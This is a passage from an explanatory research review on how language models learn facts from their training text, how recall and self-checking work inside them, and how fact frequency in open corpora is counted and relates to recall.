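Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, trace the disagreement to batch size. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 short passages, and Chang and colleagues used 2,048 longer ones. In small batches, a model that keeps seeing one document starts to overfit, fitting the exact text at the expense of everything else. Lee and colleagues found that repeating the same text stopped helping after about 20 exposures and then did harm, whereas nine paraphrases kept a 7-billion-parameter model improving until about 40. Large batches contain more unrelated text, which suppresses overfitting even without paraphrases, so paraphrases add little.

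Their main experiment compares paraphrases with what they call auxiliary views, which recast the same material as a textbook chapter, a blog post, or a set of questions and answers. They chose 36 recent documents (computer science papers, US appeals court opinions and medical case reports) that OLMo-2 had not seen in pretraining, and trained models on them for 100 steps. All conditions used the same amount of text about the documents. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice accuracy in the version of the experiment closest to real pretraining, which used batches of 1,024. Factual questions cover something a document states, and inference questions require combining statements.

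| Text added in training | Factual questions | Inference questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The auxiliary views helped even though they contained the exact answer phrases less often than the originals did. The most effective views came from the model with the least knowledge of the subjects. But even the best condition, which included views of the material in all 100 steps, raised factual accuracy by only 8 points.

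Of the four training conditions, training on auxiliary views alone gave the best multiple-choice scores but the lowest probability for the exact missing words when the model had to complete a factual sentence. Choosing a correct answer is more like checking a fact than completing a sentence is. A corpus rich in explanation and discussion could therefore improve a model's fact-checking more than its recall, and the two links in the coverage explanation may depend on different kinds of text. This is a conjecture, because Lee and colleagues did not ask the models to judge whether statements were true.

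Models can also use a fact more precisely after training on varied text about it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught facts to Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. After training on a repeated statement, accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient scoring than under strict scoring, because the models often gave only approximately right answers. After training on restatements, question–answer pairs and consequences of the fact, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

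However, varying the contexts in which a fact appears can slow learning. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) built an artificial language in which facts are fixed pairs of symbols surrounded by filler that follows simple statistical rules, so they could vary the number of contexts in which each pair appeared. In the paper's 2026 version, models trained on a pair in few contexts tied it to those contexts and failed to use it in new ones, while models trained on it in many contexts learned it more slowly. The best amount of variety therefore depended on how long training lasted. If a fact is mentioned only a few times, spreading those mentions over very different contexts might keep the model from learning it before training ends.

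Exact repetition can also hurt a model's general ability to predict text. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) devoted a tenth of the training text to repeated documents and varied how many times each one appeared. The harm was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, where the largest model did only as well as one trained without repetition using about two-thirds as much computing power. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that replacing fresh Wikipedia, programming or medical text with repeats also raised prediction error. Neither result measures factual recall, which can change differently from prediction error.

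### Editing real training text

Experimenters can control how often an invented fact appears, but invented facts lack the related text that surrounds real ones. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used real facts and reran short stretches of OLMo 2's early pretraining with some documents replaced. They first identified facts that the model began to recall correctly at the end of a stretch and kept recalling correctly afterwards. For "Paris is the capital of France", they would then replace every document in that stretch that mentioned both Paris and France with an unrelated document, and train again.

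Accuracy on the targeted facts fell, while accuracy on other facts barely changed. This is direct evidence that documents mentioning both names cause learning. They were not the only cause, however, because even without them the models scored 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers removed every document that mentioned either name. This removed 17% to 44% of all documents in the stretch, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% for the first edit.

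Some of what remained after the first edit probably came from earlier training, and some may have come from chains of documents that link the two names indirectly. Either way, the number of documents that mention both names is an incomplete measure of a fact's coverage.

Nadkarni and colleagues also used a keyword search to find documents relevant to multiple-choice exam questions. On SciQ, a set of science questions, removing these documents reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on newly learned questions from 81% to 51%. Moving relevant documents from the next stretch of training to an earlier point raised its accuracy on questions it had not yet learned from 12% to 59%. Many of the documents found by the search did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the true effect of relevant text may be larger.

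These experiments cover a few hundred to a few thousand steps near the start of pretraining, when models learn most of the facts in these tests. A fact that a model fails to learn in one stretch may appear again later in training. The results show that the text causes the learning, but not how much of a finished model's knowledge depends on any particular set of documents.

### How later training changes recall

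Post-training can reduce recall of facts that a model has already stored. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on correct question–answer pairs. On three sets of test questions, models fine-tuned on the better-known half of the facts scored 4 to 7 points higher than models fine-tuned on the lesser-known half, and as well as models fine-tuned on the full set.

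The proposed explanation is that a model can answer a question such as "What is this person's occupation?" either by using what it has stored about the person or by taking a shortcut and giving a common occupation, such as "actor". If the model has stored little about the people in the fine-tuning questions, training strengthens the shortcut. The model then pays less attention to the name in the question, even for people whose occupation it has stored.

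Ghosal and colleagues confirmed in a small simulation that later training can suppress facts even when all of them appeared in the pretraining text and the model can still supply them in the original format. The effect was smaller when pretraining was longer and when the facts appeared at more equal frequencies. Facts that appear often in pretraining are thus harder for later training to suppress. This makes it hard to tell whether post-training or coverage explains a recall error, because two model families could go through the same post-training and lose different facts if their pretraining text had covered those facts unequally.

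*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly corrupts what a model has stored about earlier ones. It also found that models make overconfident predictions about people they have never encountered as soon as they begin to learn facts about specific individuals. Fine-tuning a model to fill gaps in its coverage may therefore erase some old facts and introduce some new hallucinations.

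In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) tested continued pretraining, in which a finished model resumes predicting ordinary text, as a way to add facts. They used about 9,000 updated Wikipedia pages on 100 people and places, and after each pass through the pages they asked the model ten questions about each person or place. Prediction error on the pages fell steadily, but recall rose and fell from one pass to the next. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 100 passes on just the 100 main pages, recall peaked between the third and fifth passes and then collapsed, even though prediction error kept falling.

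The source pages contained the answers. When given the right page along with the question, the OLMo model scored 64% on frequently mentioned subjects and 61% on rare ones. The best version from continued pretraining scored 56% and 42%, a shortfall of 8 points on frequently mentioned subjects and 19 points on rare ones.

The average scores in Mousavi and colleagues' study don't fully support their conclusion that models learn updates mainly about subjects that were already common in their training text. In OLMo, continued pretraining raised recall by 7 points for common subjects and 9 points for rare ones, and the two groups also gained about equally in both Llama models. The difference appears when a subject counts as learned only once recall reaches 60%, because rare subjects started much further below that threshold (33% against 49% in OLMo). The method may also understate the benefit of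 continued pretraining, because the researchers trained small adapters on models that had already been through post-training. In Yandex's training runs, by contrast, adding pages that contained the answers raised scores.

### Applying the results to frontier models

The best-controlled experiments use models far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and the capacity estimates become uncertain when applied to real facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store everything in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. Li cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. These estimates cover different collections and rest on different assumptions about how efficiently a model stores facts and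 how much training it gets. No capacity estimate can therefore show that a particular frontier model has run out of room to store facts.

Invented biographies also differ from real knowledge in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Their attributes are independent, whereas a real person's university, employer and city are related, so a real biography may need fewer bits. But the main capacity experiments give every fact the same number of exposures, while real text has a long tail of facts that appear rarely. Ye and colleagues found that models used their capacity least efficiently under that long-tailed condition.

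Recall can also depend on the language in which a fact appears. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into pretraining text, using 200 to 300 short, varied documents per subject in each language. As its title indicates, pretraining fails to share such knowledge between languages. A model's training data could cover a fact thoroughly in Russian, and the model could still miss it when a user asks in English, so a single count of mentions across a multilingual corpus would overstate what the model can recall.

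The experiments show that changing the training text changes what a model can recall. To explain why one commercial model family recalls more facts than another, researchers would also need to know how often those facts appear in each family's training text. Anyone can search the training text of open models such as OLMo for real facts and compare the counts with the models' answers.

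## What happens inside a model when it recalls or checks a fact

A model that gives a wrong birthday may never have stored the date, or it may have stored the date and failed to retrieve it. The two failures look the same in the output, but only the first is clear evidence of a gap in the training text or in the model's capacity. Researchers try to tell them apart by examining the numbers the model computes while answering, and by changing those numbers to see whether the answer changes.

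### From a name to an answer

A language model splits its input into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its representation. The representations then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts: attention, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which transforms each token's representation separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's representation to predict the next token.

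Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how this process completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They used two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and about 1,200 sentences per model that it completed correctly. They found three steps:

1. In the early layers, the MLPs add information about the subject to the last token of its name, here "Music". The representation comes to hold many attributes, including ones the sentence doesn't ask about.
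2. The words "is owned by" pass information about the requested attribute to the final token.
3. In the upper layers, attention from the final token to the name extracts the attribute that fits, "Apple".

To test the first step, the researchers translated the name's representation into the words it made most probable. For the American football player Joe Montana, the words included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Before the first layer, the average share for the name's tokens was 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J, so the layers had added most of the information.

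To test the other two steps, the researchers blocked attention from the final token to parts of the sentence. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45%. The extraction step matched about 70% of the predictions, so some recall must work differently.

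Researchers disagree about which layers hold the facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) rewrote individual facts by changing MLP weights, and the edits worked best in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Geva and colleagues attribute more of the recall to earlier layers and to attention. An edit can succeed at a layer that the information merely passes through, so a successful edit does not show where the fact was stored. In both studies, facts about a subject become available at its name.

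### Familiar names and confident guesses

If the training text never linked Beats Music to an owner, the first step has no owner to add, but a base model must still produce a next word. An assistant can instead decline to answer if something inside it distinguishes names it has facts about from names it doesn't.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a representation down into many features that often match recognisable concepts, with only a few active at once. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated the main known-name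 feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name one.

Changing these features changed the answers. When the researchers turned up the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had earlier declined to discuss. On average, though, this reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

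The features came from the base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat model. Pretraining therefore seems to create the familiarity signal that post-training uses. If so, two model families with identical post-training could still abstain on different questions, because different names were familiar from their pretraining data. Familiarity also affects recall directly. Turning up the unknown-name feature reduced the attention that extracts attributes, even for known names.

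*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, the model wrote "Pickleball". Asked the same thing as an assistant, it apologised and said it had no record of him. Features that lead to such refusals appear to be active by default in conversations with the assistant, and features for known people and known answers suppress them. For Michael Jordan, the suppression is strong enough that the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features while the model answered the question about Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

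This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features, which held back the refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude refused. It refused without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

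A corpus that repeats a person's name but states few facts about them could therefore lead to more false answers than a corpus that omits the person, because the model would treat the name as familiar. But the Karpathy case is only one example. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. They also changed features by large amounts compared with normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question.

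### Not stored, not retrieved or not stated

A model can fail to give a correct answer in three ways:

- The fact was never stored, because the training text lacked it or the model failed to learn it.
- The fact is in the weights, but the question does not trigger it.
- The model retrieves the fact but then gives another answer or refuses.

Calderon and colleagues' passage test separates facts that were never stored from the rest, but it sets a less strict standard for storage than for recall. A fact counts as stored if the model usually supplies it in either of two tasks that include the original passage. It counts as known only if the model usually answers all four ordinary questions about it, two of them in reverse. Some of the reported gap between storage and recall comes from this difference in strictness.

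Comparing popular and obscure facts avoids the problem, because the same thresholds apply to both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the obscure ones. Most of the gap between the two groups therefore arose in recall rather than storage, at least for facts prominent enough to be on Wikipedia.

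Tests of this kind cannot show whether a model failed to retrieve a stored fact or retrieved it and gave a different answer. Refusals are the clearest example of the second case, as when a stricter refusal policy lowers a model's accuracy. When the answer is wrong, researchers have to look inside the model to tell which happened.

### Knowledge that models do not express

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's representations, such as whether its answer is correct. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), probes detected a strong signal of correctness immediately after the question, before the model had written anything. The signal weakened as the answer went on and peaked again at the words that carry the answer. In an example from *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), a long sentence about a state capital, the only such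 word is "Columbia". *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 2024 work and adds that models can encode the correct answer while consistently generating a wrong one.

A probe that separates true from false answers may only be detecting uncertainty, since a model can represent an answer as doubtful without encoding the correct one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a stricter test. For each question, they collected many possible answers, paired every correct one with every wrong one, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. They compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores from a probe of its internal representations. If the probe ranks the answers better than every output-based score does, the model has what they call hidden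 knowledge.

They illustrate this with the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The table gives two scores from Gemma 2 9B for each of six answers. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, and the second is the probability that it responds "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

| Answer | Generating it | Judging it "True" | Probe |
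|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Used as a checker, the model would have accepted both the right answer and "BMW". The probe ranked both correct answers first, but it gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct. A probe that ranks answers perfectly can therefore still be wrong about whether a single answer is correct, which is what a fact-checker has to decide.

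Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe's score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output-based score. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 generated answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, which means that much of the hidden knowledge helped only when someone supplied the answer.

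This also limits what the result shows about the three failures. The probe reads a representation of the question together with a candidate answer, so it shows that the model can recognise the answer, not that it had retrieved it without outputting it. For answers that never appeared in 1,000 attempts, a retrieval failure is the more natural explanation.

The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small mainly because asking it to judge answers brought out much of what the probe could find. Two model families could therefore store similar amounts of knowledge and still differ in how well they check answers. The study tested only one model per family, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues don't identify the cause of the difference, but list training data, training methods and model design as possibilities.

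### The reversal curse

Some facts are easy to recall in one direction and hard in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when these models were given the description and asked for the name, they were no more likely to produce the correct name than a random one.

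The steps that Geva and colleagues traced suggest a reason. The model makes a subject's attributes available as it processes the subject's name, so a question that contains "Daphne Barrington" can lead it to recall the film. If the question names only the film, the model has to start from the film's title, and training may never have linked the director to that title.

Calderon and colleagues found a milder version with real facts. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it reversed that order. Reasoning narrowed this gap from 9 points to 2. When the models chose from four options, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association and fail only to retrieve it.

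Multiple-choice results have another possible explanation, because the options contain the missing name. A model asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club can start from the option "Oasis" and recall the venue, which is the direction it learned. The model would then store the fact in one direction only. The reversal curse would still be a retrieval failure, since the weights contain the fact, but different training could prevent it.

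Two studies support this. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text. On one reversed task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, and greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They note that even trillions of tokens of ordinary text do not remove the problem, because most facts are rare and many may appear in only one order.

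The claim "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" contains both names, so a model can check it in whichever direction it learned the fact. The model may therefore catch errors about facts it cannot recall when asked in reverse.

### How a model judges a finished answer

If a model always picks the most probable next token, the probabilities that produced its answer offer little reason to reject it. Kumaran and colleagues looked for a separate signal that forms once the answer is complete. They compare this signal to human memory, in which people may fail to recall a name but recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

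The main experiment gave Gemma 3 27B 7,227 questions from TriviaQA. The model answered each question and rated its confidence in words. It then saw its own answer, judged it correct ("Y") or not ("N"), and answered again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second. The model flagged about 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, which gives a sensitivity of 1.67 and a threshold of 1.34. (The paper gives the threshold as −1.34 because it treats "Y" as the signal.) Gemma could thus distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, but its threshold for flagging an answer was so high that it missed most of its errors.

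The researchers found the signal at the line break immediately after the answer. A probe there predicted the later "Y" or "N" with an AUROC of 0.986. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random case of one type above a random case of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. The best combination of outward measures, including stated confidence and whether the answer was correct, reached 0.908. The model processes each token using only the text up to that point, and the line break comes before the request to verify, so the verdict had largely formed before the model reached that request.

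The 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, not how well it predicts whether the answer is correct. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only at 0.46 with the answer's correctness. When Gemma wrongly accepted an answer, the internal signal usually favoured acceptance too.

To test whether the model uses the signal, the researchers replaced the representations of the answer's tokens with averages, which cut sensitivity from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring only the line break's original representation at layer 30 raised it to 0.89. Disabling the line break alone had no effect, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. At some layers, disabling both had a larger effect than disabling the answer token alone. The signal at the line break can therefore support error detection, but the model can also detect errors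 without it.

Another experiment used wrong answers that Gemma had not written. For each of 1,929 questions, GPT-4o wrote a plausible wrong answer, a clearly wrong one on a related topic, and one from an unrelated field. The prompt attributed each to "the candidate".

| Type of wrong answer | Flagged as wrong | Sensitivity | Replaced with another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 69% | 2.57 | 75% |
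| Clearly wrong, related topic | 89% | 3.07 | 93% |
| Unrelated | 98% | 5.08 | 99% |

Kumaran and colleagues call the figures in the last column self-correction rates, but the rates include every changed answer, right or wrong. When Gemma changed an answer, the new one was correct 83 to 89% of the time. Gemma had already answered most of these questions correctly on its own, so it was usually repeating an answer it could recall.

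The rising rates fit the idea that checkers need stored facts mainly to catch plausible errors, since they can reject an unrelated answer by recognizing roughly what kind of answer the question calls for. On the same questions, Gemma flagged only 41% of its own wrong answers. This could reflect a bias towards its own answers, but its errors also fall on the questions where its stored knowledge is weakest, while GPT-4o's wrong answers covered the whole set. A fairer comparison would use other models' wrong answers only on questions that Gemma had answered incorrectly.

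Part of the signal is not specific to facts. The researchers repeated the experiment with MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A probe trained on those judgements predicted Gemma's verdicts on trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.934, but a probe trained on trivia did much worse on MNLI, at 0.587. Some of a model's skill at checking facts may therefore come from a general ability to judge answers, which more facts in the training text would not necessarily improve.

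Kumaran and colleagues also argue that the signal is independent of how reliably the model can recall an answer, which they estimated from 20 sampled answers per question. Their stronger evidence is a regression in which the line-break signal helped predict whether the second answer was correct even after accounting for this reliability. They also found that the probes for the signal and for reliability used almost perpendicular directions in the network's representations, but this doesn't establish independence, because scores along perpendicular directions can still be correlated across questions.

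### Detecting an error without being able to fix it

Gemma replaced 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had accepted. About a third of the replacements were correct, so it fixed roughly one in six of its original errors. Its stated confidence did not predict which replacements would be correct. The probe did slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.614 for Gemma and 0.679 for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error. The Gemma result only weakly supports this, because a control using only the wording and length of the questions and answers reached 0.585 in predicting whether second answers were correct.

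Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether a signal that detects errors can also correct them. They trained probes on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, using 500 TriviaQA questions. Just before each answer began, they shifted the model's representations along the direction that separated correct from wrong answers, trying six strengths. The probes detected errors better than chance in the larger models, but the intervention corrected no wrong answers in any model.

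Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that a change at one layer and one position may be too crude. Another possible explanation is that a direction shared by all errors cannot contain the answer to any particular question, so moving a representation towards "correct" does not supply a missing fact, such as a birthday.

Interventions that add a specific fact have worked better. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, added vectors for occupations to GPT-J's representations of people's first names. The model ranked the intended occupation first 5% of the time when given only a name, and 66% of the time with the vector added. The information came from each person's biography, so the method supplied a fact that the model lacked.

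These experiments also show the limits of probes. A successful probe shows that information is present in a representation, but not that the model uses it. In Gemma, probes could predict the verdict from several tokens after the line break, yet restoring those tokens did not repair error detection. A probe can also fail even though the information is present, because a simple classifier may not be able to read it. What a probe detects also depends on its training labels. A probe trained on a model's verdicts predicts those verdicts, and one trained on correct and wrong answers may instead detect how difficult the question is. In the five largest models that Roy and colleagues tested, a simple measure based on output probabilities detected errors better than the probe did, although only the probe could predict errors before the model began to answer.

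### Which failures more coverage would fix

When a model has never stored a fact, the obvious remedy is to add it to the training text, but using a larger model may also help. Calderon and colleagues classed 85% of Wikipedia facts as not stored in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, but only 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one. Many of the facts missing from the small model were therefore probably already in the family's training text.

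Calderon and colleagues mainly recommend better post-training and more reasoning for facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve. In GPT-5.2, such facts accounted for more than 70% of the failures that remained even with reasoning. Poor training-data coverage may also be part of the cause. Retrieval was worst for facts from rarely viewed pages and for questions that reversed the order of the text, which suggests that the training data stated these facts rarely or in only one form. Stating a fact more often, in both directions and in different contexts, might make it easier to retrieve as well as to store. This remains a hypothesis, because page views are only a rough guide to how often a corpus states a fact.

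More training-data coverage would do little for a model that retrieves a fact but refuses to state it, or for a checker that has a high threshold for flagging errors, because both problems have more to do with caution than with missing knowledge. When a model guesses about a familiar name, adding the missing facts to the training data should help, but adding more mentions of the name without those facts could make such guesses more common.

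## Counting facts in known training corpora

A few developers have published their training corpora, so researchers can count how often a fact appears and compare the count with the models' answers. If coverage determines recall, a model should do best on the facts that appear most often in its corpus.

Unlike most training experiments, these counts cover thousands of real facts. But researchers did not control how often each fact appeared, so the fame of the subjects could explain some of the results. Post-training is less of a concern because most of these studies use base models.

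### Documents that mention both names

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made one of the first large counts. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" were treated as the same person. Processing five corpora took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

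BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions when about 10 training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Accuracy rose by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of documents. The GPT-Neo models, which were trained on a different corpus, showed the same trend.

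Larger models were also more accurate. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest. But for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a BLOOM model would need 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy. This is millions of times larger than any model they tested, so the estimate is only a rough illustration.

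To test whether questions about rare facts are harder, Kandpal and colleagues measured how accurately people answered questions with the relevant text provided. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, and GPT-Neo models showed a similar pattern when given the right Wikipedia paragraph. The rare questions were therefore no harder to understand. They could still be harder to guess, but this test cannot detect that because the text supplies the answer.

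The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. Before the second run, they deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and barely changed on those that had few.

They concluded that the link is probably causal, but the design leaves some doubt. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, and the comparison covers only questions whose documents they had deleted, so it cannot separate the effect of the deletion from that of shorter training. The first model also did poorly on the rare questions, so accuracy could not fall much further. The later experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues is stronger evidence that the deleted documents themselves matter, because accuracy on other facts barely changed.

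### Do different corpora cover different facts?

If every developer's corpus covers the same facts, coverage cannot explain why model families differ. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents in each of the five corpora. The rank correlations between corpora, where 1 means an identical order, ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, even though different groups assembled the corpora independently. A fact that is common in one corpus is usually common in the others, so model families trained on English text of this kind should mostly make errors on the same facts.

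Corpora that rank facts similarly can still differ greatly in how many documents they contain for each fact. C4 and OpenWebText have a rank correlation of 0.96, but C4 contains about eight times as much text. A fact with 80 documents in C4 might have 10 in OpenWebText, and the training experiments suggest that such a gap can affect recall.

The comparison also leaves out the cases where corpora are most likely to differ. It covers only English text, so it cannot test whether coverage explains results such as the Yandex model's advantage on Russian facts. The researchers discarded questions with a count of zero as probable linking errors, although the corpus may have lacked some of those facts.

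### How each method miscounts

No method counts statements of a fact directly. Each counts something easier to find and misses in its own way.

| Method | What it counts | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entity linking | Documents in which a program recognises both names | Includes documents that mention both names but don't state the fact |
| Name search | Documents that contain the exact names | Misses "the team" and confuses different things with the same name |
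| Word sequences (n-grams) | Exact runs of words or word pieces | Misses the same fact in other words |

Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 questions. Only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some useful information. Counting just the name in the question or just the name in the answer predicted accuracy less well than counting documents with both. When the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither single-name count correlated with accuracy.

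*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) measured how much name searches miscount mentions of an entity. An article about a quarterback may call his team "Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" or "the team", and then use "Buffalo" for the city. The researchers labelled such mentions throughout English Wikipedia by combining its hyperlinks with an entity linker and a program that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. They then retrieved passages for each of 1,000 entities and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each passage mentioned the entity.

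At least 97% of the passages found through the labels were correct, regardless of how many were retrieved. The share fell to 84% for a search on the entity's main name, and to 27% for a search that ignored capital letters and included alternative names. Adding alternative names mostly brought in incorrect passages, although it was expected to find more mentions.

Random counting errors usually make a correlation look weaker than it is, so they are more likely to hide a link between frequency and recall than to create one. Systematic errors are more of a problem. For example, "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so a name search counts documents in both languages together.

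### Following mentions through training

Gottesman and colleagues trained 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters on their labelled Wikipedia and saved thousands of checkpoints. They tested the models on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. The number of passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer predicted accuracy better than Wikipedia page views or the count for either name alone.

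Their models correctly answered 66% of questions about pairs that often appear together, but only 7.4% of all PopQA questions, most of which concern obscure facts. Larger models did better on pairs that appeared together in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer pairs. Kandpal and colleagues found gains on rare facts with much larger models, so size may make little difference for rarer pairs only among small models.

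The models sometimes forgot facts that appeared often in their training data. Between checkpoints 20,000 steps apart, they forgot 5.2% of facts that had appeared in more than 1,000 passages and learned 8% of those that had appeared in ten or fewer. Forgetting increased with frequency, perhaps partly because the models had learned more of the frequent facts and so had more of them to forget.

How the text refers to people and places may also matter. Among the most frequent facts, those that the model answered correctly had more passages that gave both names, rather than using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". A model could therefore learn a fact better from one corpus than from another that mentions it just as often.

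### Frequency and specificity

A count of shared documents ignores how often each name appears elsewhere. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. For a subject *s* and an answer *o*, they calculate

*I*(*s*, *o*) = *P*(*s*, *o*) × log₂[*P*(*s*, *o*) / (*P*(*s*) × *P*(*o*))]

where *P*(*s*) and *P*(*o*) are the shares of documents that contain each name, and *P*(*s*, *o*) is the share that contains both. The logarithm is large when the names appear together much more often than they would by chance. The researchers take the logarithm of *I* and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, which gives a score they call MI. They then add the model's number of parameters, *Φ*:

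SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log₂ *Φ*)

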